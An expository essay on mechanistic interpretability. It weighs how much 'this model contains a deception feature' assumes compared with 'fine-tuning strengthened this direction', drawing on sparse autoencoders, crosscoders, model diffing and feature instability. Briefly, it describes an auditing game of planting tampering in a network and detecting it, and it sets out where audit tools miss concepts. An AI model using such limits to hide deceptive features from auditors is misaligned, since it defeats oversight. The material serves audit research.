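# Claims about what changed inside a model and claims about what it contains

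## Features, fine-tuning and the idea of comparing two models

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. One intended use is the safety audit, in which researchers examine a language model's internals before its release for problems that ordinary testing could miss. Two claims in an audit can sound alike and concern the same model, yet rest on different evidence. An auditor might write, "this model contains a deception feature". This is an absolute claim, a claim that one model contains or lacks a given feature. The auditor might also write, "fine-tuning strengthened this direction", meaning that a later round of training made one pattern in the model's internal numbers more pronounced. This is a differential claim, a claim about how one model differs from another, in this case its own earlier version.

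A reader has some reason to trust a claim about what changed between two versions of a model more than a claim about what one version contains. To check the first kind, an auditor runs both versions on the same text, measures the same quantity in each and subtracts, without having to decide what the pattern means. An auditor who reports a deception feature claims much more: that "deception" names something inside the model, that the method found this thing and not something similar, and that the label is right. The label alone is hard to defend. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. Whether language models have intentions is in dispute. An auditor could easily give the same label to a pattern that appears when a model writes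 a liar's lines in a story, or when it simply gets something wrong.

Still, the claim about strengthening relies on assumptions. Researchers had to choose the direction and have grounds for treating it as the same direction in both versions of the model.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called its activation at that layer, which can have thousands of entries in a large model. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is an arrow of length one in the same space. The strength of an activation along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the activation (3, 4) has strength 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8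 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and strength 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 along (0.8, −0.6). An auditor who writes that fine-tuning strengthened a direction means that the strengths of activations along it increased over some set of texts.

A feature is a property or concept, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge, that researchers take a model to represent, usually as a direction among its activations. This usage rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes as the idea that "intermediate layers of language models store features linearly". Researchers often also call the direction itself a feature, which causes confusion. Williams and colleagues recommend philosophy's distinction between the vehicle of a representation (here the direction) and its content (the concept the direction stands for). An auditor can identify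 the vehicle correctly and still be mistaken about its content.

In real networks, a neuron (a single entry in the list) tends to respond in several unrelated contexts rather than represent one feature. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They had no list of any real model's true features to check against, so they created synthetic data with features they had fixed in advance. They made each feature absent most of the time because many features of the natural world are rare.

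Feature directions can overlap with little interference if the features are rarely active together. For example, three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, so that each has strength −0.5 along the other two. If one feature is active with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a rule that ignores negative readings recovers the right answer. If two are active, each of them reads 0.5 and the third reads −1, so the rule still picks the right pair but at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel and every reading is 0. Overlap can be much smaller in higher dimensions. Two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space typically have a strength of only about 0.03 along each other. Using random constructions of this sort, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that neurons can hold an exponential number of features under the linear representation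 hypothesis. The proof shows that this is possible, but whether a particular trained network works this way is an empirical question.

### Dictionaries and steering

If features do lie in superposition, reading neurons one at a time will not turn them up, and researchers have to search for directions. They do this by learning a dictionary, a list of directions with which they can write each activation as a sum of just a few. One entry of a dictionary is a latent. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rebuild one model's activations from a few active latents. For an activation x it computes

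x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where each d is a direction, each f is the strength with which that latent is active, and m is far larger than the number of entries in x. In the standard form, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) sets out, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

with x̂ for the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term penalises bad rebuilding. The right-hand term penalises activity in the latents, and so pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The researcher sets λ and thereby decides how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error.

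This procedure does not involve concepts. Researchers, or another language model working for them, label each latent afterwards by reading the texts on which it is active. A latent is therefore the product of a fit and may not match a feature of the model. The match is even less certain because the researcher also chooses m, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) disputes that any such dictionary yields the one standard set of units.

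Researchers can test a latent's label by steering, which means adding or removing a direction in a running model to see how its output changes. The best-known case comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As David Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, when researchers amplified a latent they had linked to the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge obsessively in its answers. Researchers can also suppress a latent. If suppressing one that supposedly drives censorship makes a model's answers consistently less censored, that is evidence that the latent contributes to the censorship and is not merely correlated with it.

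### Realism and instrumentalism

People who agree that steering works, at least sometimes, can still disagree about what it proves. Realism about features is the view that features exist in the model independently of the method that finds them. Instrumentalism is the view that features are useful descriptions, which one should judge by prediction and control and not by whether they exist. Both terms are older than language models. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) makes the same distinction about representations in the brain, where realists hold that neural representations exist and are scientifically useful, and instrumentalists hold that they are useful fictions.

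Lewis Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in his own name, gives the clearest account of the realist picture, though he rejects its ambitious form. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates two readings of the linear representation hypothesis. On the weak reading, some or many of the features that a network uses are directions. On the strong reading, all or the vast majority are. Smith also finds a further assumption in much of the field, monosemanticity, which holds that each direction stands for one thing that a person can understand in isolation. If the strong reading and monosemanticity were both true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, and an auditor could check each entry for danger. Researchers have proposed this approach, called enumerative safety.

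Smith doubts both parts. It is unclear what makes a concept simple enough to deserve one direction. "Dog" could be simple or a compound of the breeds, and "greyhound" may or may not need its own direction. Some variables inside a computation may also have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that matches nothing in its input or output, so a researcher who labels latents by reading input texts would probably never make sense of it. Smith concedes that few researchers may hold the strong hypothesis as he states it, but he objects that research plans rely on it anyway. He thinks the weak reading is well supported. In his view, the dispute matters more for exhaustive guarantees than for existence proofs. If only some features are real, a researcher can still find an example of worrying behaviour but can't certify a model by listing its contents.

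The best short case for realism about features is the no-miracles argument from philosophy of science, which says that if a theory's entities did not exist, even approximately, its success would be a miracle. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies this argument to neural networks, while granting that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. Applied to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the argument is roughly that the sparse autoencoder was not trained to look for the bridge. It found a direction by compressing the model's activations. That direction was active on texts about the bridge, and turning it up filled the output with references to the bridge. The easy explanation is that the model had been using something like this direction all along.

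Williams and colleagues state the other side well. They want researchers to judge ways of dividing up a network "by how effectively they support causal understanding, prediction, and intervention", and not by whether they match a unique real structure. They compare this to the life sciences, where different scientists study organs, cells and molecules, and no level is the only correct one. Strictly this is pluralism, since a pluralist can grant that organs and cells all exist. An instrumentalist goes further and drops the question of existence. Smith gives an example that suits instrumentalism, drawn from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one may model a system as if it had explicit representations simply because doing so predicts well. Someone who treats a pocket calculator as storing and adding numbers will predict its behaviour correctly, whatever its circuits do in detail. On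 this view, the bridge experiment shows that the description is useful for working with the model, and a different dictionary might have provided an equally useful one.

The choice between realism and instrumentalism matters in practice to an auditor because it changes what a report of a deception feature means. A realist means that they have discovered something about the model, while an instrumentalist means that a certain description has predicted the model's behaviour so far.

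### From reviewing code to reviewing models

Comparing two models seemed to offer a way to audit one without first cataloguing its contents. Researchers had long compared neural networks, but mostly by scoring how similar two whole networks' activations were, which gives an auditor a number without showing what differs. A more ambitious project is to identify the differences themselves. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) write in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that, to their knowledge, OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group, first stated this problem in 2018. Chris Olah, who led the team, presented it as an important safety strategy in a talk at a 2019 workshop in Iceland.

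In November 2019, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, publicly described model diffing in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a long summary of Olah's thinking that Olah called "pretty accurate". The post describes model diffing as systematically comparing models to find what differs "from the point of view of high-level concepts and abstractions". Hubinger suggested that an overseer could use it during training to follow how a model was changing. The post also describes the "auditing game" played by Olah's team. One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it classifies any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher gets only the altered network and has to work out what the tampering was from the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. The case for diffing is, in effect, that giving the second researcher the original network too should make the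 search far narrower.

Lindsey and colleagues explain the idea by comparing it to software updates. When programmers update a program, a "diff" tool lists the lines that changed, and reviewers read those. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) points out that nobody approves an update by rereading a million lines when only 50 have changed. The post also describes an encyclopaedia editor who checks only the new entries in a new edition, because any new errors must be there. Both analogies assume that the earlier version was trustworthy.

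Fine-tuning seems to suit the idea of comparing two models. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further, for instance to answer questions as an assistant, which produces a fine-tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues observe that, according to many theoretical arguments about risk, fine-tuned models are more likely to be dangerous than base models, especially after reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. They also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned versions. So there may be a small set of changes to find in a model that otherwise stays mostly the same.

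A tool can compare two versions of a program line by line, but a neural network has no lines of text. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can be compared. However, fine-tuning can slightly shift a great many of them at once, and no reviewer can read a long table of small shifts. Describing what changed in terms a person can assess requires units that apply to both models.

In a note of October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once. It has one set of latents, a shared dictionary, and each latent has a separate direction in each model. If a latent's direction has almost no length in one of two models, the crosscoder has assigned that latent to the other model only. They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model, and the latents fell into three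 clear groups: shared, base only and fine-tuned only. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, under half a percent of the total. They called the work preliminary and could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents.

The term has since spread. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) applies it to methods that need access only to a model's outputs, and Anthropic's 2026 post reports comparisons between models from different companies. One result in the post shows how easily the two sorts of claim are confused. A modified crosscoder picked out a latent that the researchers labelled "Chinese Communist Party alignment", and they describe the feature as present in two Chinese models and absent from the American models used for comparison. The experiment compared models, but "present" and "absent" are absolute claims about what each model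 contains.

One view is that a differential claim needs weaker assumptions about the reality of features than an absolute claim does, because whatever is arbitrary in a dictionary applies to both models and should drop out of the comparison. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy still shows correctly how much weight someone has gained. The opposing view is that a differential claim still relies on a realist assumption. To report a change as a change in concepts, a researcher must first describe both models with a single list of latents and assume that the list suits each of them. But a dictionary may fit one model better than the other, and the comparison could then be wrong, just as a scale gives the wrong difference if its error changes between weighings.

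## What it takes to say that a model contains or lacks a concept

Whether differential claims need weaker assumptions than absolute claims depends on how much absolute claims assume. An absolute claim can be a presence claim, that at least one of the model's features stands for some concept C, or an absence claim, that none does. Finding one such feature establishes presence, whatever else the auditor has missed. An absence claim covers every feature in the model, so a search that finds nothing supports it only if the search would probably have found such a feature if one existed.

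Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a deception feature, and searches for it with a method that never gives false positives. If the method would find an existing feature nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If it would find one three times out of ten, the probability falls only to about 41%. To learn the success rate, the auditor would have to try the method on models already known to have the feature.

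### What "contains" can mean

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates three claims that are easy to confuse and need separate tests. A latent may predict a text's sentiment, it may let researchers steer the model towards a sentiment, or the model itself may use it to judge sentiment.

To show that a latent predicts C, researchers test it on texts they did not use to select it and compare it with a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. They also have to account for chance, because among tens of thousands of latents a few will track almost anything by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* does this by giving each latent a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link to the answer. The experiment covered the 512 most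 active of 32,768 latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to about one in ten, 129 latents beat their copies by enough to count as predictors of whether a review was positive. The paper treats these latents as real, but the test shows only that they carry information about sentiment, not that the rest of the network uses them. The guarantee on false discoveries also relies on treating latent strengths as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation because they are often zero.

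Steering needs different controls. A researcher who swaps in the rebuilt activation with one latent turned up has also thrown away the reconstruction error, and either change could be responsible for the new output. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error. If h is the original activation, D the dictionary's directions, z the latent strengths and z′ the edited strengths, the researcher runs the model on

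h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

so that only the edit changes anything. Comparing it with other edits of the same size then shows whether this particular direction matters. Even so, the experiment establishes only what happens when someone makes the edit. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, points out that researchers have to push a latent beyond its usual level to get a noticeable effect, and that this often reduces the model to nonsense.

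The hardest thing to show is that the model itself uses a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit works for the wrong reason. In a simplified version, the activation consists of two numbers, a and b. a is 1 when a text is positive and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. b is normally always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. The model determines sentiment elsewhere. A researcher picks the direction halfway between the two, (0.71, 0.71), and copies the activation's strength along it from a run on a positive text into a run on a negative one. This changes the activation in the negative run from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Because b is no longer 0, the later layers respond and the answer can change. The direction therefore predicts and steers sentiment, even though the model doesn't use it without the edit.

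The opposite mistake is possible too. Removing a feature that a model uses may change nothing if the model has another route to the same answer.

Philosophers usually use "representation" in the demanding sense. Williams and colleagues describe a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts three similar criteria from Harding (2023): information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The last requires that a pattern representing dogs can be wrong, for instance by being active on a blurred photograph of a fox. An auditor who reports that a model represents deception is therefore claiming more than a good predictor or a successful steering experiment can show.

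### Why a silent latent is weak evidence of absence

A model may still contain C even if an auditor finds no latent for C in the dictionary, or finds one that stays inactive where C ought to matter. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a search can fail because the researcher examined the wrong activations, the dictionary's constraints ruled the feature out, the training data contained too little of the concept, or the autoencoder computed the latent strengths badly.

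The sparsity penalty used to train a dictionary can, on its own, hide a concept. Suppose a model stores "red" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), so that a red circle gives the activation (1, 0), a blue square (0, 1) and a red square (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs all three exactly, and the latent strengths for a red square add up to 2. A third latent for "red square", along (0.71, 0.71), reduces that sum to 1.41. Training penalises the sum, so it favours the extra latent. But then the "red" latent does not activate on red squares, and an auditor who relied on it would conclude that the model had not registered their colour, although the model's activation is unchanged.

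Researchers call this feature absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a latent for words beginning with S that activates on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%, which other latents have absorbed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a related problem, feature splitting, as what happens when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent in a small one and together cover the same cases with almost no overlap. After a split, an auditor could search the larger dictionary for C and find no single latent for it, even though several latents together covered it.

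### Different dictionaries for the same model

Concluding that a model lacks a concept because a dictionary has no latent for it also assumes that another dictionary would also lack one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this assumption by training two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed for the starting weights differed. Each latent has one direction for computing its strength and another for rebuilding the activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one for the greatest overall similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner on both directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time, which allows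 an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

Only 42% of the latents were shared between the two dictionaries. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30% with dictionaries of 131,000 latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unshared latents made sense. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. The latent it was matched with in the other dictionary responded to odd characters inside longer words. An auditor who had only the other dictionary might have reported that the model had no feature for country names in case citations.

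Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of latent strengths than for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries of the penalised type had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

The size of a dictionary changes its contents as well. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether dictionaries reach a canonical set of units, meaning one that is complete and whose units do not break down further. To test completeness, the researchers moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some only duplicated what existing latents captured, but others improved the reconstructed activations, which showed that the smaller dictionary had missed something. To test whether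 latents break down, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions. They found that the latents of a large dictionary were often combinations of latents from a smaller one. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

Good scores also don't guarantee that a dictionary's latents would reappear in another dictionary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet even the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference and were about as good at detecting a given concept with a single latent.

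Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data would yield nearly the same dictionary and latent strengths, apart from the order and sign of the entries. They prove that the strengths can differ even when the dictionary is perfectly stable. For example, the dictionary with "red", "square" and "red square" can represent a red square exactly as one unit of "red" plus one of "square", or as 1.41 units of "red square". Two autoencoders with identical directions could therefore disagree about whether "red" is active. Nelson and colleagues also prove that the strengths become nearly unique under certain conditions. The main one is roughly that the directions in use are close to perpendicular, which fails here because "red square" lies between the other two.

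Finding a model's true features requires agreement between runs, but agreement does not guarantee that the features are true. Since the penalty favours the "red square" latent, every run on those objects might learn it. The dictionaries would then agree perfectly while including a feature that the model, by construction, does not have.

### Unstable latents and stable subspaces

Disagreement between runs would matter less if they were dividing up the same region of activation space in different ways. Two perpendicular directions on a sheet of paper can be combined to reach any point on the sheet, and so can the same two directions after rotation. The points that a set of directions can reach in this way make up the subspace they span.

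In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between. The unstable latents, defined as those reappearing in at most 5% of runs, were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for the stable ones. The descriptions of unstable latents more often concerned spelling and punctuation. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable latents from one run spanned much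 the same subspace as those from another.

So the instability looks more like different runs describing the same activations in different ways than like noise, at least in this model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies one source of it, a single dominant component of the activations that different runs rebuild with different latents. This helps an auditor only a little. The unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the full activation space, so knowing that a feature lies in their subspace narrows down its direction very little. A dangerous concept that comes up rarely could also be the kind that ends up among the unstable latents.

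### The realist's case

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) supports realism by proving a uniqueness result for a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. The result assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed, well-spaced list, and that the features occur in enough combinations and strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe every activation with fewer than K latents at a time, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K. The "red square" latent is an exception only because every red square produces the same activation. If redness and squareness varied in strength independently, one latent could not represent both.

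The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Between 26% and 59% matched across dictionaries trained on different kinds of text. Some broad latents that had split at middle sizes reappeared in the largest dictionaries. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not prove the hypothesis, and embedding models are not the chat models that auditors care most about. Still, the 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the view that a dictionary's contents are arbitrary.

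The philosophical case is the no-miracles argument, which an appendix to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* spells out. Scientific theories have accurately predicted things nobody had yet observed. According to the argument, this success is better explained without a miracle, so we should conclude that our best theories are approximately true and that the things they describe, such as electrons, are real.

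The appendix applies the argument to neural networks twice. It first treats a trained network as the theory. The network makes accurate predictions on data it has never seen, so its internal patterns probably correspond to things in the world. The appendix then treats a researcher's explanation of the network as the theory. If the explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations behave as representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the network to work in some quite different way. The appendix concludes that "we ought to be realists about features", where features are the variables of the network's computation, and that a network's own internal explanation is unique.

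An instrumentalist can accept the general argument but deny that it applies to the latents in a dictionary. A network's success may show that it contains structure matching the world, but not that this structure consists of directions. The paper does not commit to directions, and it acknowledges in a footnote that the tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to show that an explanation is faithful. Passing a test is even weaker evidence when researchers try many candidates. The appendix mentions that an early formal version of the no-miracles argument committed the base-rate fallacy, and the same risk arises here. If 10 of 1,000 proposed labels are right, and wrong labels pass a test 5% of the time, about 50 wrong labels will pass alongside the 10 right ones.

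The instrumentalist's best objection is that very different dictionaries are about equally successful, which undermines the premise that success without truth would be a miracle. When dictionaries share 2% of their latents with a reference and rebuild activations nearly as well, that success cannot show that each has the right list of latents. In Grindrod's analogy, someone who prints every English word on its own sheet and cuts each sheet into ten columns can rebuild the words by combining columns, but the columns are not parts of the words' meanings. He grants that latents, unlike columns, often look interpretable, and that this counts in favour of treating them as units of meaning. But Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on randomised networks, which had learned nothing, got overall interpretability scores similar to those for trained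 networks in several settings.

A realist can still hold that the features shared by successful dictionaries are real, and there is decent evidence for this. The stable latents in GPT-2 carried most of the signal, and many latents in the embedding models persisted across sizes. The no-miracles argument gives some support to realism about those features, but little to the idea that any particular dictionary is an inventory of the model.

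### Which absolute claims need realism

Auditors can make many of their claims without an inventory of the model's concepts. "This latent predicts C on new texts" reports a measurement, and "adding this direction makes the model talk about C" reports the result of an experiment. An instrumentalist can make both claims without reservation. The direction doesn't have to come from a dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of steering a Llama model's output language in which a direction computed by subtracting average activations scored 84.5 and one built with a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the dictionary, but the simple direction worked without one.

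The claim "the model uses a feature for C when it decides" requires more, because it assumes that C corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. This is realism about that one feature. The claim doesn't require every feature to be a direction or anyone to be able to list them all, so the weak reading of the linear representation hypothesis is enough. An instrumentalist would restate the claim as a prediction about how the model will respond to a range of interventions, and in most audits both versions would lead to the same tests.

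Strong realism is hard to avoid when claiming that a model lacks a concept. Anyone who says "this model has no concept of C" is assuming that there is a definite fact about which concepts the model has, and that the search covered all the forms C could take, including a split or unstable latent. Some claims about what changed inside a model require the same assumptions, since saying that fine-tuning introduced a concept implies that the base model lacked it. An auditor who can't defend these assumptions can still make a narrower claim about a specific search, for example that no classifier trained on layer 12 distinguished honest from deceptive answers better than chance on a given set of texts.

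## Why a claim about a difference might assume less

Differential claims vary widely in how much they assume, and some assume as much as any absolute claim. After running a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same texts, an auditor might write any of these sentences:

- (a) The two models' outputs differ.
- (b) At layer 12, the two models' activations on the same token differ by this vector.
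- (c) The fine-tuned model has more of feature F than the base model.
- (d) The fine-tuned model has feature F and the base model lacks it.

Two terms from causal inference help rank these claims by how much they assume. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines both and urges interpretability researchers to state their claims in these terms. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. The evidence is enough to support a claim that holds under every hypothesis in that set. A claim that holds under only some of them needs a further assumption.

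### What each claim assumes

The claim that two models' outputs differ assumes the least. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so an auditor can compare these probabilities without looking inside either model, as long as both receive the same input under the same settings. A claim that includes a judgement, such as that the fine-tuned model's answers are less honest, assumes more because someone has to define honesty and score it.

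To claim that two models' activations differ by a certain vector, the auditor needs access to the internals of both models. The entries of the two activations must also correspond, or subtracting one from the other makes no sense. Suppose the base model's activation is (2, 1) and the fine-tuned model's is (2, 3), so the difference is (0, 2). If the fine-tuned model stored the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (3, 2), the difference would be (1, 1), even if its later layers were adjusted for the new order and its behavior stayed the same. As long as the entries correspond, the auditor doesn't need a dictionary or a view on whether features exist.

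The claim that one model has "more of F" than another requires a direction for F, grounds for thinking the direction stands for F in both models, and a common scale. The scale is easy to overlook. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base model. If fine-tuning makes every activation 10% longer, the strength along every direction grows by 10%, and an auditor could truthfully report "more of F" for any F. A useful claim would have to show that F grew more than other features. Still, the claim concerns one feature and doesn't require a complete list of the model's features. An instrumentalist can accept it by treating F as the name of a direction that has predicted the same kind of behaviour in both models.

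The claim that one model has F and the other lacks it combines a presence claim with an absence claim, so it requires everything an absence claim requires. A crosscoder may seem to support this claim when it assigns a latent only to the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues found that the base model's activations can still contain the concept that the latent represents, which the crosscoder reconstructs using other latents.

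This ranking orders claims by how much an auditor has to assume, not by which claims imply which others. If the fine-tuned model has F on some text and the base model lacks it, then the fine-tuned model has more of F, and the activations must differ. But a difference in activations at layer 12 does not imply a difference in outputs, because later layers may not use it. Outputs can also differ when the activations at layer 12 are identical, if fine-tuning changed only later layers.

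### One change described in two ways

The activations (2, 1) and (2, 3) show why a list of changes needs more than a vector does. An auditor whose dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would write them as

before: (2, 1) = 2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1)

after: (2, 3) = 2(1, 0) + 3(0, 1)

and would report that one existing feature grew from 1 to 3. Another auditor's dictionary also contains (1, 1), and with it the same activations can become

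before: (2, 1) = 1(1, 1) + 1(1, 0)

after: (2, 3) = 2(1, 1) + 1(0, 1)

This auditor would report that one feature vanished, one appeared and one doubled. The vector (0, 2) is the same in both reports, but the list of changes depends on the dictionary.

The quality of the fit does not show which report is right, because both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, using two latents at a time. But the usual sparsity penalty favours the dictionary with the extra latent, as it did with "red square". With (1, 1) rescaled to length one, as (0.71, 0.71), the larger dictionary's latent strengths add up to 2.41 before and 3.83 after, compared with 3 and 5 for the smaller one. On these two activations, standard training would therefore favour the report with three changes, whatever the model was doing.

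In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the two reports belong to one equivalence class. They give the same vector, but in one report (0, 1) is a feature that fine-tuning introduced, and in the other it was already there. Whether they agree about "more of F" depends on how the auditor measures F. The activation's dot product with (0, 1) rises from 1 to 3 regardless of what else is in the dictionary. The strength that the dictionary assigns to the latent rises from 1 to 3 in one case and from 0 to 1 in the other.

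Measuring along a fixed direction therefore gives a stable number, but it doesn't show that the direction was the right one to measure. The strength along (0.71, 0.71) also rises, from 2.12 to 3.54, because that direction overlaps with (0, 1). An auditor who had started with it would have reported, just as accurately, that fine-tuning strengthened it.

Activations on many more tokens could distinguish between the dictionaries. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem gives strict conditions under which only one dictionary can describe all activations with so few latents at a time. But that evidence would come from how well each dictionary describes the activations, not from subtracting one model from the other.

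### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Even if claims about new features are demanding, one can argue that comparing two models makes more modest claims easier to defend. The argument has four premises: errors common to both models cancel, the models share coordinates because they share an origin, fine-tuning changes little, and fine-tuning is a known cause to test against.

Suppose an auditor measures a direction linked to refusing requests, and its average strength over some texts is 0.62 in the base model and 0.80 in the fine-tuned model. If the method's results are 0.2 too high for both models, the true values are 0.42 and 0.60, but the error cancels in the subtraction and the difference is still 0.18. An auditor who treated anything above 0.5 as proof that a model has the feature would wrongly conclude that the base model has it, but would still measure the increase correctly.

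Now suppose the result is 0.2 too high for the base model but only 0.1 too high for the fine-tuned model. The true values are 0.42 and 0.70, so the real increase is 0.28, and the auditor's figure of 0.18 misses more than a third of it. In general,

measured difference = true difference + (error in fine-tuned model − error in base model)

so the measured difference is correct only if the two errors are equal. Two perfect measurements have equal errors of zero, so anyone who can defend both absolute values can also defend the difference. The reverse isn't true, because the errors can be equal and large. In that sense a differential claim does assume less.

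However, this compares a claim about the difference with two absolute claims. A claim about the difference does not always assume less than a single absolute claim. If the method is accurate for the fine-tuned model but 0.1 too high for the base model, the absolute value for the fine-tuned model is right and the difference is wrong. An auditor who cares only about the model going on sale may therefore take on an extra assumption by comparing it with its predecessor.

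Some shared errors don't cancel. If the method gives half the true strength in both models, the true values are 1.24 and 1.60, and the true increase is 0.36, twice the measured one. The sign of the change and the ratio between the values are still right, so the auditor can say that the direction strengthened by 29%, but not by how much in absolute terms. Subtracting also increases random error. If each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.07. Using the same texts for both models helps because it makes their errors similar. If those errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation for the difference falls to about 0.02.

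Subtraction also doesn't correct a wrong label. If the direction labeled "refusal" actually tracks politeness, the auditor has reported an increase in politeness as an increase in refusal.

Equal errors are hard to guarantee even when researchers compare only outputs. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) examines when measurements of trained models can support a comparison. A prompt may make every question easier, and averaging over more questions doesn't remove that shift. Li and Ni therefore test every model on the same fixed set of prompts, so that a shift common to all the models cancels out. But some shifts affect models differently. On 2,365 multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy test, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples. With two solved examples, Qwen2-1.5B won by 16.6 points. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B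 a lead of 6.4 points and hides the reversal.

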